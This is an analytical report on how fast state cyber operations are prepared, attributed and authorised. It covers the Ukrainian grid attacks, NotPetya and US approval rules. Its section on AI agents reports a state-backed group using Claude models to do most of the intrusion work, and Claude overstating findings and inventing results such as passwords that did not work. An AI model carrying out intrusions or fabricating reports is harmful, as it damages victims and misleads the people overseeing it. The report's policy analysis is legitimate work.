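Ukraine's December 2015 blackout is the best-documented case of what attackers can do with long preparation. SANS and E-ISAC thought the attackers' strongest capability was the long reconnaissance that let them strike several sites together, rather than their tools or technical expertise. The attackers took at least 27 substations offline, and probably more, since one company alone reported losing 30.

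An American team later travelled to Ukraine and interviewed staff at six organisations, but could not examine the technical evidence. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), the resulting US government alert, reports that several people outside the companies had operated the breakers. Three of the six organisations had been broken into but not disrupted, so the attackers had prepared more access than they used.

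Much of the attackers' preparation went into slowing the repair. They flooded a call centre with calls, disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, erased the control rooms' computers and scheduled the companies' own backup power to cut out. Engineers were still able to close the breakers by hand. One company had its substations back after three hours, and all the customers had power within six. The computers took longer to restore, and all three companies were still running with restrictions two months later.

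The outage took 19 months of work, but its effect was small. Maschmeyer estimates that it affected less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's population and that the lost electricity amounted to about 0.015 per cent of a day's consumption.

In 2016 the group attempted a more ambitious attack. At 11:53 pm on 17 December, its software cut off a substation near Kyiv that was carrying 202.9 megawatts, which Maschmeyer estimates was enough for around 600,000 Ukrainian households. The grid operator had learned from the previous year and switched to manual control. It began restoring power after 30 minutes, according to conference slides by Slowik (2018), and finished after 75.

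Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, argues that the attackers meant the blackout to be only the first step. They also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault can destroy it. Engineers hurrying to restore power by hand, their best means of recovery, would then presumably have worked without this protection and might have wrecked the equipment themselves.

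The attack on the relays failed because the attackers used the wrong network addresses. A Ukrainian security expert told Maschmeyer that the hackers were "just people" who had "screwed it up at some point". A test on realistic equipment would probably have caught the error, so even their longest preparation may have been too short.

The division of the first attack's 19 months into phases is less certain than it looks. Maschmeyer ends the five months of gaining access in October 2014, when a security company reported that Sandworm was targeting energy firms, so the length of that phase seems to depend on when outsiders found evidence. The fourteen months of learning are the remaining time until the blackout, and nobody observed the attackers studying throughout. SANS and E-ISAC start their timeline in March 2015, which makes the whole attack nine months long.

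### Healey's objections and Maschmeyer's reply

Healey liked the trilemma but thought Maschmeyer had misjudged its scope. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Healey argues that Second World War bomber commanders also had to balance speed, intensity and control, so finding this trade-off in cyber operations does not prove that subversion causes it.

Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answered that a bomb has the same explosive power whether or not the victim knows it is coming. A cyber operation works through the victim's own system and usually fails if the victim discovers it first. This is a good reply on preparation time, because a factory can make bombs before anyone has chosen a target, while much of the work of attacking the Ukrainian grid was useful only against the particular companies targeted.

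Healey also wanted to add secrecy as a fourth variable. The Russian spies who got into the software company SolarWinds were slow because they took great care to stay hidden, whereas the Chinese group Hafnium made little effort to hide and broke into more than 30,000 email servers. Maschmeyer objected that both operations were spying and that all subversion requires secrecy. He added that Hafnium had started small and expanded only after a security company exposed it.

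I think that last fact supports Healey's view. A group that no longer had much secrecy to protect went faster, which suggests that other operations were slow partly because the attackers were trying to stay hidden. Attackers can choose to give up secrecy to move faster, especially if they expect to be discovered soon anyway.

Healey's most important objection concerns attacks in which one intrusion gives access to many victims. The Russian spies gained access to 18,000 organisations through SolarWinds and exploited over a hundred of them. NotPetya took six months to prepare, or about half a minute for each of the 500,000 Ukrainian computers it disabled. The attackers saved time by learning one supplier's systems instead of each victim's.

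Maschmeyer replied that larger scale brings less control, and that an attacker who cannot predict the damage will struggle to use the attack for a political goal. He asked what a government would gain by destroying an internet that it also uses. His argument is about how useful such an attack would be, so it doesn't rule out that a government that mainly wants chaos could prepare one fairly quickly. Healey thought that governments might accept more risk if they feared for their survival.

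### Is the slowness a matter of organisation?

*Cyber Operations Aren't Slow — Our Thinking Is* (Neslony, 2026), the War on the Rocks article that called for faster US operations, offers a different explanation. It draws on more than 20 years in American cyber operations and opens with a call on a Friday afternoon. Militants had seized an aid worker and would move her within the hour, and special forces wanted cyber operators to find her in 30 minutes. The operators considered that far too little time.

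Neslony accepts that the trilemma describes how US Cyber Command has worked but attributes it to how the force was built, calling it "not a law of physics". The command adopted the habits of the National Security Agency, where operations unfold over months or years. It has about 6,200 people in 135 teams. Most of these people either can only use tools others have made, or know particular tools and networks well but can't write new code. When no existing tool fits the target, they have to wait for one of the few dozen people who can build or adapt a tool.

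Neslony says these few can deliver speed, control and intensity together but does not name an operation in which they did, perhaps because of secrecy. The successes the article does describe are finding a person, helping the Treasury freeze a terrorist's accounts and collecting evidence for an indictment. These can be very valuable, but they do little to the target's computers, and Maschmeyer would expect such low-intensity operations to be able to combine speed with control.

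The two also disagree less than the article's title suggests. Neslony concedes that operations like Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine's grid take months or years to develop, and argues that the command should not organise itself only around them. So organisation probably explains much of the delay in small operations that support troops or investigators, but much less of the delay in sabotaging a well-defended plant.

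Still, a shortage of skilled people may have slowed the large operations too. Sandworm presumably had few members who understood both malicious software and electrical substations. Some of its 19 months may have been spent waiting for them, but from outside we can't separate this from the time needed to work on the target itself. AI could also shorten delays caused by a lack of experts. Neslony wants the best operators to build their methods into AI agents, which would handle reconnaissance, check access and choose tools, so that ordinary staff could concentrate on judgement.

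### What AI agents have done so far

The clearest public account of AI in a real operation is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company found that a group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Anthropic's Claude models to break into organisations. The group targeted about 30, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded with a handful.

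Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence it worked for one to four hours, from exploring a target to getting inside, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another it spent two to six hours on a victim's database, and a person took five to 20 minutes to decide what to steal. At the busiest times it performed several operations a second.

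The attackers sped up their preparation enormously while keeping the important decisions for themselves, including when to move from looking around to breaking in and when to use stolen passwords to go further. Removing the person would have saved them very little time. Even if we pair the longest review of a break-in with the shortest run by the software, the person accounts for ten minutes out of 70.

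Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The campaign was also purely espionage, so it is weak evidence of how quickly AI could learn to run a power station. Anthropic could see only the activity that went through its own model. It also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that security teams should use AI for defence, though it seems to have little reason to exaggerate a story that embarrasses its own product.

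Models have improved a great deal since then. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, distinguishes between finding flaws and exploiting them. It measures exploitation with an index that combines about fifteen tests. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months.

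The improvement in finding flaws is harder to establish. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their software. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also put up as much as $100 million in credits, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

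Neither skill would necessarily have saved the 2015 attackers much time. SANS and E-ISAC saw no sign that they exploited a software flaw to get into the companies. The attackers could instead rely on staff to open a document and on passwords they stole afterwards. Maschmeyer cites evidence that the group was using a then-unknown Windows flaw against energy firms in 2014, so such a flaw may have helped them at some point. But they seem to have spent most of their time on what they did once they were inside.

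Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) come closer to this later work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. The revision raises the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

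AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small and weakly defended company, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up. A month later, a newer version completed that range in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Shah (2026) reported these figures for the Pakistani broadcaster ARY in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

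The newest result is from 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls, whose designers had not deliberately left a way through. The two OpenAI models found one in every run they completed, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours without human help, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), which also reports that the pace of progress had surprised the institute. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had advised on the ranges, responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

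AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer watching. AISI found that these models trailed the best ones by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025, although it warned that they might not match the latest jumps as quickly. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to mean that, by June 2026, they had concluded that nobody could keep these abilities from malicious users any longer.

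The ranges differ from real targets in ways that matter for preparation time. AISI says that its earlier ones had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so going slowly had no advantage. They also started with the attacker already having access to the network. And getting through a simulated network in five hours does not show that a model can work out how a particular substation will behave when the power goes off.

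### How much time AI would save

Total preparation time is the sum of the stages. If the stages originally took t₁, t₂ and so on, and AI makes them s₁, s₂ and so on times faster, the new total is

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + …

Take Maschmeyer's figures for the 2015 grid attack, with five months to gain access and fourteen to learn the target. Suppose AI makes access ten times faster and learning twice as fast. Then access takes half a month and learning takes seven, which makes 7.5 months in all. If both become ten times faster, the total is 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9 months. All the speed-ups in this table are hypothetical:

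| Access | Learning | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 19 months |
| 10 times faster | No change | 14.5 months |
| 10 times faster | 2 times faster | 7.5 months |
| 100 times faster | 2 times faster | 7.05 months |
| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 1.9 months |

As other stages get faster, the slowest one soon takes up most of the total time. Speeding up access a hundredfold instead of tenfold saves less than two more weeks, and learning still takes seven months. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it is why spectacular results in breaking into networks may shorten a whole operation less than expected.

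Some evidence supports a tenfold speed-up in the early stages. Palo Alto Networks, a security company quoted by Epoch AI, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into its own systems) in under three weeks, which is more than 17 times faster. But the company sells security products, and its testers did not have to avoid detection.

Any estimate of how much AI speeds up learning an industrial target is much more of a guess. An AI agent can read manuals and stolen documents far faster than a person can. But it can't make the operators run a rare procedure for it to watch, and if somebody may notice, it can't safely probe the equipment as fast as it can think. If three of the fourteen months were unavoidable waiting and AI did everything else ten times faster, the total would be 0.5 + 1.1 + 3 = 4.6 months, more than double what it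 would be without the waiting.

The real attackers may also have waited by choice, for instance to cause a blackout just before Christmas. They could have saved that time without AI. If the shorter timeline from SANS and E-ISAC is right, preparation took only nine months, and a tenfold speed-up of every stage would cut it to less than one month.

AI might also improve attacks without making them quicker. Attackers who can do the same work in half the time could use the other half to test more carefully or prepare more targets. With more testing, Sandworm might have found its mistake with the relays in 2016. Maschmeyer expects new technology to change the trade-off but not eliminate it. He also expects AI to help defenders detect intrusions, but Healey doubts that more than a small minority will be able to afford it.

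A government that started from nothing at the beginning of a two-week crisis would have to compress 575 days of work into 14 to cause a blackout like that of 2015 before the crisis ended. Everything, including the waiting, would have to happen about 41 times faster. That seems out of reach for an attack on a new physical target, though perhaps not for a crude attack on many ordinary office networks.

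A government that prepared its access years earlier does not have this problem. It can trigger the attack as soon as its leaders decide to, and the long preparation helps the victim only if somebody noticed it at the time. Such stockpiling is limited because access stops working over time. Neslony complains that footholds in foreign networks are fragile and often unusable when a crisis comes, since the owner may have changed a password or replaced a machine. AI agents could plausibly check and renew many footholds at once, which may threaten the buffer more than faster preparation does, because attackers could keep far more targets ready.

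An attacker's months of preparation help defenders only if they act on what they find. The Ukrainian companies discovered the intruders long before December 2015 and did nothing, so a faster attacker would have made little difference to them. An organisation that investigates an alarm within a few days could still stop an operation that takes 1.9 months, while one that reviews its logs every quarter might catch a 7.5-month operation but miss the shorter one.

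## Attribution and response: how long governments took to act after major attacks

After an attack has done its damage, the victim's government still has to work out who was responsible and decide how to respond. In the best-known cases since 2008, this took from days to years, and governments did not respond more quickly to the faster attacks. The intervals in brackets start at the attack's discovery.

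| Incident | How fast it took effect | Discovered | A government names the attacker | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon breach | Spread quietly through military networks | October 2008 | August 2010, only as a foreign intelligence agency | Flash-drive ban, November 2008; no known retaliation |
| Stuxnet | Damaged centrifuges over many months | June 2010 | Iran blames the US and Israel, April 2011 | Attacks on US banks from December 2011, mostly from September 2012 |
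| Sony Pictures | Wiped computers in a day, after weeks of theft | 24 November 2014 | US, 19 December 2014 (25 days) | Sanctions, 2 January 2015 (39 days) |
| US election | Stolen emails leaked from June to November | Late April 2016 | US, 7 October 2016 (over 5 months) | Sanctions, 28 December 2016 (8 months) |
| NotPetya | 10,000 computers at one company in 90 seconds | 27 June 2017 | Ukraine, 1 July 2017 (4 days); UK and US, 15 February 2018 (233 days) | US sanctions, 15 March 2018 (261 days) |
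| SolarWinds | Spying for about nine months | Public on 13 December 2020 | US, tentatively on 5 January 2021 (23 days), formally on 15 April (123 days) | Sanctions and expulsions, 15 April 2021 (123 days) |
| Viasat | Disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems within hours | 24 February 2022 | US, UK and EU, 10 May 2022 (75 days) | None announced with the accusation |
| Norwegian dam | Opened a valve for four hours | 7 April 2025 | Norway, 13 August 2025 (128 days) | None announced with the accusation |
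| Polish energy sites | Damaged equipment within a day | 29 December 2025 | Poland, 15 January 2026 (17 days) | None announced with the accusation |

These are public acts, and governments sometimes do more than they announce. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian officers in The Hague trying to break into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The Dutch put them on a plane home at once but told the public only in October, so anyone who dated the response by the announcement would think it took six months rather than hours. North Korea's internet connection failed for several hours three days after the United States had blamed it for the Sony attack, and nobody has established why. Iran never claimed the attacks on American banks, and the main evidence linking them to Stuxnet is a leaked document in which the NSA described them as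 retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme.

### NotPetya: 90 seconds and 233 days

On 27 June 2017 NotPetya reached its first victims through the Ukrainian accounting software M.E.Doc. Merck, an American drug maker, used M.E.Doc in Ukraine. NotPetya spread to about 10,000 computers on Merck's global network within 90 seconds of the first infection and to 20,000 within five minutes, according to *Reliance on war exclusion clause after cyberattack fails*, the law firm Stibbe's account of the insurance case that followed. In total, it infected about 40,000. The 90-second figure is Merck's own, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*.

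If the program started from a single machine, it doubled 13.3 times to reach 10,000, or once every 6.8 seconds, which is slightly faster than Slammer. The next doubling took 210 seconds, presumably because the program was running out of machines it could reach. Merck may have had several infected machines at the start, in which case the early doublings were slower. Either way, nobody at Merck could have reviewed anything in time, so the case for automatic blocking is about as strong here as it was with Slammer.

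The damage went far beyond Ukraine, although the security firm ESET put 80 per cent of it there. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* reports that Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its computer systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. It puts the losses of three victims, one of them an unnamed large American drug maker, at nearly $1 billion. Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, so either the unnamed company is not Merck or the two figures count different things.

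Ukraine was the first to respond. On 1 July its security service, the SBU, said that Russian security services were involved and that the attack was meant to destroy data and spread panic (Reuters, *Ukraine Blames Russian Security Services for Recent Cyber Attack*, 2017). As evidence, it said the same hackers had attacked Ukraine's financial, transport and energy systems in December 2016 (RFE/RL, *Ukraine Security Service Blames Russia For Recent Cyberattack*). Ukraine took four days to make the accusation, but it was already fighting Russian-backed forces and had little to lose, and other governments took longer to join it.

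In November the CIA concluded with high confidence that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was responsible. The public learned this in January 2018, when officials told The Washington Post, according to Dark Reading's *CIA* (2018). Britain formally accused Russia on 15 February, and the White House followed within hours, promising "international consequences". An official declined to say what these would be (Government Executive's *White House Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018)).

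American analysts needed at most about five months to reach high confidence, and between 77 and 106 of the 233 days passed after that. Some of this time probably went into coordinating with Britain and other allies. Axios noted that the White House had been reluctant to criticise Russia. No public evidence shows how much either factor contributed to the delay.

Four weeks later, the United States put sanctions on five organisations and 19 people, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*. Three of the organisations and 13 of the people were sanctioned for online propaganda during the election, which was unrelated to NotPetya. The rest were two Russian intelligence services and six people acting for the GRU, but both services and four of the six had already been under American sanctions since December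 2016. The response to what the White House called the most destructive and costly cyber attack in history therefore added two people acting for the GRU to the sanctions list. It also used a newer law that made the sanctions harder to lift.

Prosecutors charged six GRU officers in October 2020, more than three years after the attack. Merck's dispute with its insurers lasted longer. The insurers had refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike action by a government. An appeal court ruled in May 2023 that this exclusion requires military action and does not cover an attack on a civilian accounting-software company, whoever was behind it (New Jersey Courts, *Merck & Co., Inc. et al. vs. ACE*). The court could therefore decide who should pay without deciding whether Russia was responsible. The remaining insurers appealed, but both sides agreed to drop the case in January 2024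 (Supreme Court of New Jersey, *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company*).

### From a computer to a government

Investigators begin with what the attackers left behind, such as malicious code, log entries and server addresses. NotPetya was disguised as ransomware, which locks data and demands payment, so they first had to establish that it was sabotage. Technical traces are more useful for linking an attack to earlier ones than for identifying whom the attackers work for, partly because anyone can copy code. In *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010), an officer who had worked on the 2008 Pentagon breach said that Russian hackers had used the code before, then added, "But who knows?"

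When other evidence doesn't identify the attacker, intelligence agencies can use informants and intercepted communications. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) also includes history and geopolitics as sources of evidence. How long attribution takes depends a lot on whether an agency was already watching the right people. The New York Times reported in 2015 that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks years before the Sony attack, which would help explain how the United States could name North Korea in 25 days.

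Attribution can mean identifying the machine that an attack came from, the person who operated it or the party ultimately responsible, a distinction that Egloff and Smeets (2021) take from Lin in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*. A network administrator who wants to block traffic needs to identify only the machine, whereas a prosecutor needs a person and a foreign minister needs a government. Egloff and Smeets also reproduce Healey's ten-level scale of government responsibility, which runs from governments that would help to stop an attack to those whose own forces carry it out. In between are governments that encourage or ignore private hackers, and it is much less obvious how a victim may fairly respond to them.

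A government can be sure which country was behind an attack before it is sure which unit carried it out. Poland's prime minister blamed groups linked to Russian services 17 days after the December 2025 attack. Two weeks later, CERT Polska connected the attackers' servers to a group that American officials say is part of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while ESET and Dragos thought the attackers were Sandworm, which belongs to the GRU. Which agency was responsible matters for an indictment but hardly affects a protest to Moscow.

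Analysts report both how likely such a conclusion is to be true and how good the evidence for it is, and readers easily confuse the two. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that the GRU was "almost certainly" responsible for a series of attacks, it meant a probability of at least 95 per cent, and it held that view with high confidence (UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games*). In *Confidence assessment*, a guide to these terms by the security company Sophos, high confidence requires consistent, good-quality reporting from several sources, few gaps and little sign of deception, but a judgement that meets this standard can still be wrong.

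Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, described a higher standard. He said that when the White House names a country from the podium, as it did over Sony and NotPetya, that means "100 percent" confidence (SC Magazine's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*). That can't be literally true, but it suggests how much certainty officials want before they accuse another country, and the last few per cent probably take the longest to reach.

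The final step in attribution is a political judgment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was almost certainly responsible for NotPetya. Ministers then judged that the Kremlin was responsible, and the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* gives the "broader context" as part of the reason. Forensic evidence could not have settled whether the Kremlin approved the attack.

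Healey thinks the responsible nation is usually easy to identify, because serious attacks happen during political crises in which everybody knows who the adversary is (Atlantic Council). The SBU's quick answer fits this well. But officials were also reasoning from a current crisis in 1998, when they suspected Iraq of an intrusion by Californian teenagers. Their mistake shows why political context is a poor reason to use force, even though it suggests a suspect quickly.

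### Time that governments chose to take

A government that knows who attacked it may still have reasons to delay saying so, and Egloff and Smeets list several. An accusation may reveal how the government found out, after which the intruders change their methods and the government can no longer watch them. An ally watching the same intruders may lose its view too. Officials also have to consider their relations with the accused country and what they will do after the accusation. However, a security company or a newspaper may publish first, so that officials no longer control the timing, as happened with the CIA's conclusion on NotPetya.

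The urgency of an accusation depends on its purpose. Egloff and Smeets mention setting standards of behaviour, deterring the attacker, building ties with allies and protecting an agency's budget, all of which can wait a month, but helping other potential victims is urgent. They quote Anne Neuberger, who was running the NSA's cybersecurity directorate in 2020, on why it had publicly linked the exploitation of a particular flaw to the GRU. She explained that network administrators get far more warnings than they can deal with, and that they move faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using a flaw. But a government can also publish the technical details immediately and name the country later.

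The American response to Russian interference in the 2016 election is the clearest case of a mostly political delay. Staff at the Democratic National Committee noticed the intrusion in late April, and its security company publicly blamed Russian intelligence on 14 June. The American government did not do so until 7 October, although President Obama had warned Vladimir Putin in person in September. The Senate intelligence committee later found that the administration held back because of the bitterly partisan atmosphere, because it feared a public warning would itself damage trust in the election, and because it took time to be sure of the attribution. The administration imposed sanctions after the vote.

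Governments could act quickly when they wanted to. In mid-February 2022, attackers flooded Ukrainian banks and the defence ministry with traffic. The United States blamed the GRU about three days later, and Neuberger, by then at the White House, called that speed very unusual. Washington was trying to expose Russia's plans before the invasion, a reason to hurry that it had lacked in 2017.

A joint accusation is harder to dismiss, but coordinating one adds time because each ally has to look at the evidence and get its own ministers to agree. Australia joined Britain and the United States in blaming Russia for NotPetya. The Australian Government's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia* presented its work with international partners as part of deterring such attacks. The European Union, whose members must all consent to sanctions, first imposed them on cyber attackers in July 2020.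 Those sanctions covered NotPetya, which had happened three years earlier.

### Why waiting was usually affordable

By the time Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya, the program had long since finished spreading. Sanctions in July 2017 would not have recovered one file that they failed to recover in March 2018. Roughly, the expected cost of waiting is

h × d × p

where h is the harm that the attack is still doing each day, d is the number of days the government waits, and p is the chance that acting sooner would have stopped that harm. For an attack like NotPetya, h shrinks as victims rebuild their computers, and p is close to zero throughout because retaliation doesn't repair anything. Waiting can still weaken deterrence if it convinces the attacker that nothing will happen, but a delay of months seems unlikely to do this if a serious response follows. With NotPetya the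 weakness of the response was probably the larger problem.

Most victims could also absorb the loss. Wilde (2024), in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, argues that Ukraine could often bear the damage from Russia's attacks on civilian services and that it adapted to them. One of his examples is Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. In late 2023 the GRU knocked its network offline, giving up long-standing secret access to do so, and the company restored service within days. Damage that a country can bear might not have seemed bearable to an individual, such as a patient at Heritage Valley whose records had disappeared.

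A government that waits is also less likely to accuse the wrong country. It has time to win allies' support, and it may gather enough evidence to charge individuals by name.

### When delay cost the victim

Delay matters more when the attack is still going on. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers over thefts from American companies that went back to 2006, and the thefts had continued each year without an effective response. If spies take secrets worth $1 million a day and retaliation has a 20 per cent chance of stopping them, waiting 100 days costs an expected $20 million, while waiting an extra hour costs about $8,000. Losses like these are a good reason to decide in weeks instead of years, but they add very little to the case for letting a machine decide.

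The 2016 election set a deadline for the government's response. Stolen emails came out all summer, and a new series began within hours of the October accusation and continued until the vote. An earlier response might have discouraged some of these releases or, as the administration feared, provoked something worse. But the government had several months to decide, and it spent most of them deliberating.

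In the SolarWinds case, the harmful delay came before anyone detected the attack. Russian spies had been sending out tampered software updates since about March 2020, but the American government learned of it only in December, when the security company FireEye discovered that it was itself a victim. Washington then took four months to impose sanctions. That delay mattered much less, because sanctions do not remove intruders from a network, and victims could start removing them as soon as FireEye and others published what to look for.

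Removing an intruder can also take a long time. In 2008 NSA analysts found a worm called agent.btz on the Pentagon's networks for secret and top-secret material (Chesney 2011, in *Uncertain Rules of Engagement in Cyberspace*). The security firm Symantec had rated the worm's family a very low risk, but cleaning up took nearly 14 months, and a ban on flash drives lasted until February 2010. General Kevin Chilton, who led the command responsible, said that he had asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month.

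The Pentagon could take 14 months because agent.btz did not stop anybody from working, and because the secret networks had so little connection to the public internet that the spies may never have received anything. Healey's *Cyber Effects in Warfare* suggests that if the breach had happened during fighting with Russia, the American military might have had to abandon the whole network until it had solved the problem. Commanders would have had to make that choice quickly, perhaps in hours, and on little more than a suspicion, though retaliating would not have restored the network.

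The attack on Viasat came closer to this. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled modems that used Viasat's satellite network. Wilde thinks they probably hoped to impede Ukrainian military communications, though he also cites a Ukrainian official's later view that the effect was not huge. Ukrainian units that lost their connection needed another one that day. The formal accusation came 75 days later. It did not help those units reconnect, and Ukraine hardly needed it to know that it was under attack.

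### Whether governments are getting faster

Egloff and Smeets think states have become better at attributing cyber operations, often with help from private companies. Response times show no matching improvement. The United States took 25 days to blame North Korea for the 2014 Sony hack, and longer to attribute NotPetya, SolarWinds (counting to the formal accusation) and Viasat. The two European cases from 2025 took 17 and 128 days.

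Britain's response times to GRU attacks alone varied just as much. The UK government took less than four months to publicly blame the GRU for the October 2019 attack on Georgian websites and broadcasters. It took about seven months to do so for the March 2018 attempt to get into the Foreign Office's computers, and 32 months for the February 2018 attack on the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics. The same agencies were investigating the same service, so the differences probably had more to do with the difficulty of each case and when ministers chose to act than with the agencies' skill.

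Nine incidents are too few to show a trend, and they are not a random sample. They are famous because someone eventually made an accusation, so the sample omits cases that governments solved but kept quiet about and cases they never solved. Some dates also depend on which statement counts as the attribution. SolarWinds took 123 days to attribute, or 23 if we count the tentative statement.

Faster attribution would shorten the response only where attribution caused the delay. In 2016 sanctions came almost three months after the accusation, in the Sony case two weeks after, and in the SolarWinds case on the same day. The NotPetya sanctions took eight and a half months. Proving the GRU's guilt in a day, instead of by November, could have cut at most five months from that, and only if ministers had been ready to act on the proof.

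## Authorisation: who had to approve an operation, and how the rules were loosened

A government that knows who attacked it still has to authorise a response. In the United States this could take weeks or months, even for operations against an enemy it was already bombing. Much of the delay came from rules that officials had written themselves, so a president can shorten it by signing new ones, as President Trump did in 2018. Changing the rules does not shorten the months it takes to learn how a foreign power station works.

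The evidence on these rules is uneven. The main directive of the Obama years is public because Edward Snowden leaked it. Its replacement remains classified, and outsiders know it only from officials' descriptions. The best record of how approval worked in practice is a set of heavily censored papers that the government released under the Freedom of Information Act. They concern Glowing Symphony, an operation against Islamic State.

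### From a proposal to an order

If US Cyber Command wanted to delete propaganda that Islamic State kept on a rented server in a friendly country in 2016, its planners first had to assemble a strike package, according to the command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*. The package contained a plan of the operation, a legal review, and assessments of the political and military consequences and of what American intelligence would gain or lose. For instance, a spy agency might be reading the messages that passed through the server, and deleting the files would prompt Islamic State to move elsewhere.

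The planners also estimated collateral effects, such as damage to other customers' files on the same machine. They appear to have expected none from Glowing Symphony, but the operation still went through review at the highest level.

The next step was deconfliction, which means checking that an operation will not disrupt somebody else's. Cyber Command sent the plan to other agencies, briefed the State Department and the Pentagon's policy staff by video, and held a conference for the main participants. A targeting board confirmed that Islamic State was a valid military target, and the package then went to the Justice Department.

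An agency that disagreed could formally refuse to concur. If Cyber Command could not settle the dispute, its commander took it to the defence secretary. It could then go to the Deputies Committee, where the second-ranking officials of the national security departments meet, and then to the Principals Committee, where the top officials meet.

### Presidential Policy Directive 20

Presidential Policy Directive 20 governed much of this process. President Obama signed it in October 2012, seven months after General Alexander told Congress that he was pushing for quicker rules of engagement. The Guardian published the leaked text on 7 June 2013, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*, a guide by the privacy group EPIC.

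The White House directive, formally titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, set new rules mostly for operations meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy something on other people's computers, whether in attack or defence. It did not restrict network defence, so administrators and their software could still block traffic and remove malicious code from the government's own computers.

The president had to approve any operation that the agency in charge thought reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These were loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, and serious foreign policy or economic harm. The government also needed the consent of any country where it expected an effect, or that hosted the American computers used for the operation. It did not need consent for military action that the president had approved, for self-defence,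 or if the president made an exception.

Gary Corn, Cyber Command's former senior lawyer, is one of the sharpest critics of the process. In *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology*, he quotes Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich of the Joint Staff, who said that "anyone could stop the process at any point".

A little arithmetic shows why this slows things down even if every agency is reasonable. For responses to attacks, the directive lists ten departments and agencies that should coordinate. Suppose the Pentagon proposes an operation and each of the other nine independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is

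0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

About six proposals in ten would then meet at least one objection. The 90 per cent figure is invented, and real agencies do not judge independently. A bad plan will draw objections from several of them at once, so fewer proposals would be disputed. But the more agencies have to agree, the more often a proposal has to go to a higher level for a decision.

The directive also let the defence secretary, or another agency head with suitable authority, act without the president's prior approval against an imminent threat or an attack in progress if there was no time to ask. The action had to be non-lethal, no larger or longer than necessary, and needed to prevent imminent loss of life or damage of lasting national importance. It was allowed only if ordinary network defence or law enforcement was insufficient. The official had to consult other agencies where practicable and tell the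 president as soon as feasible.

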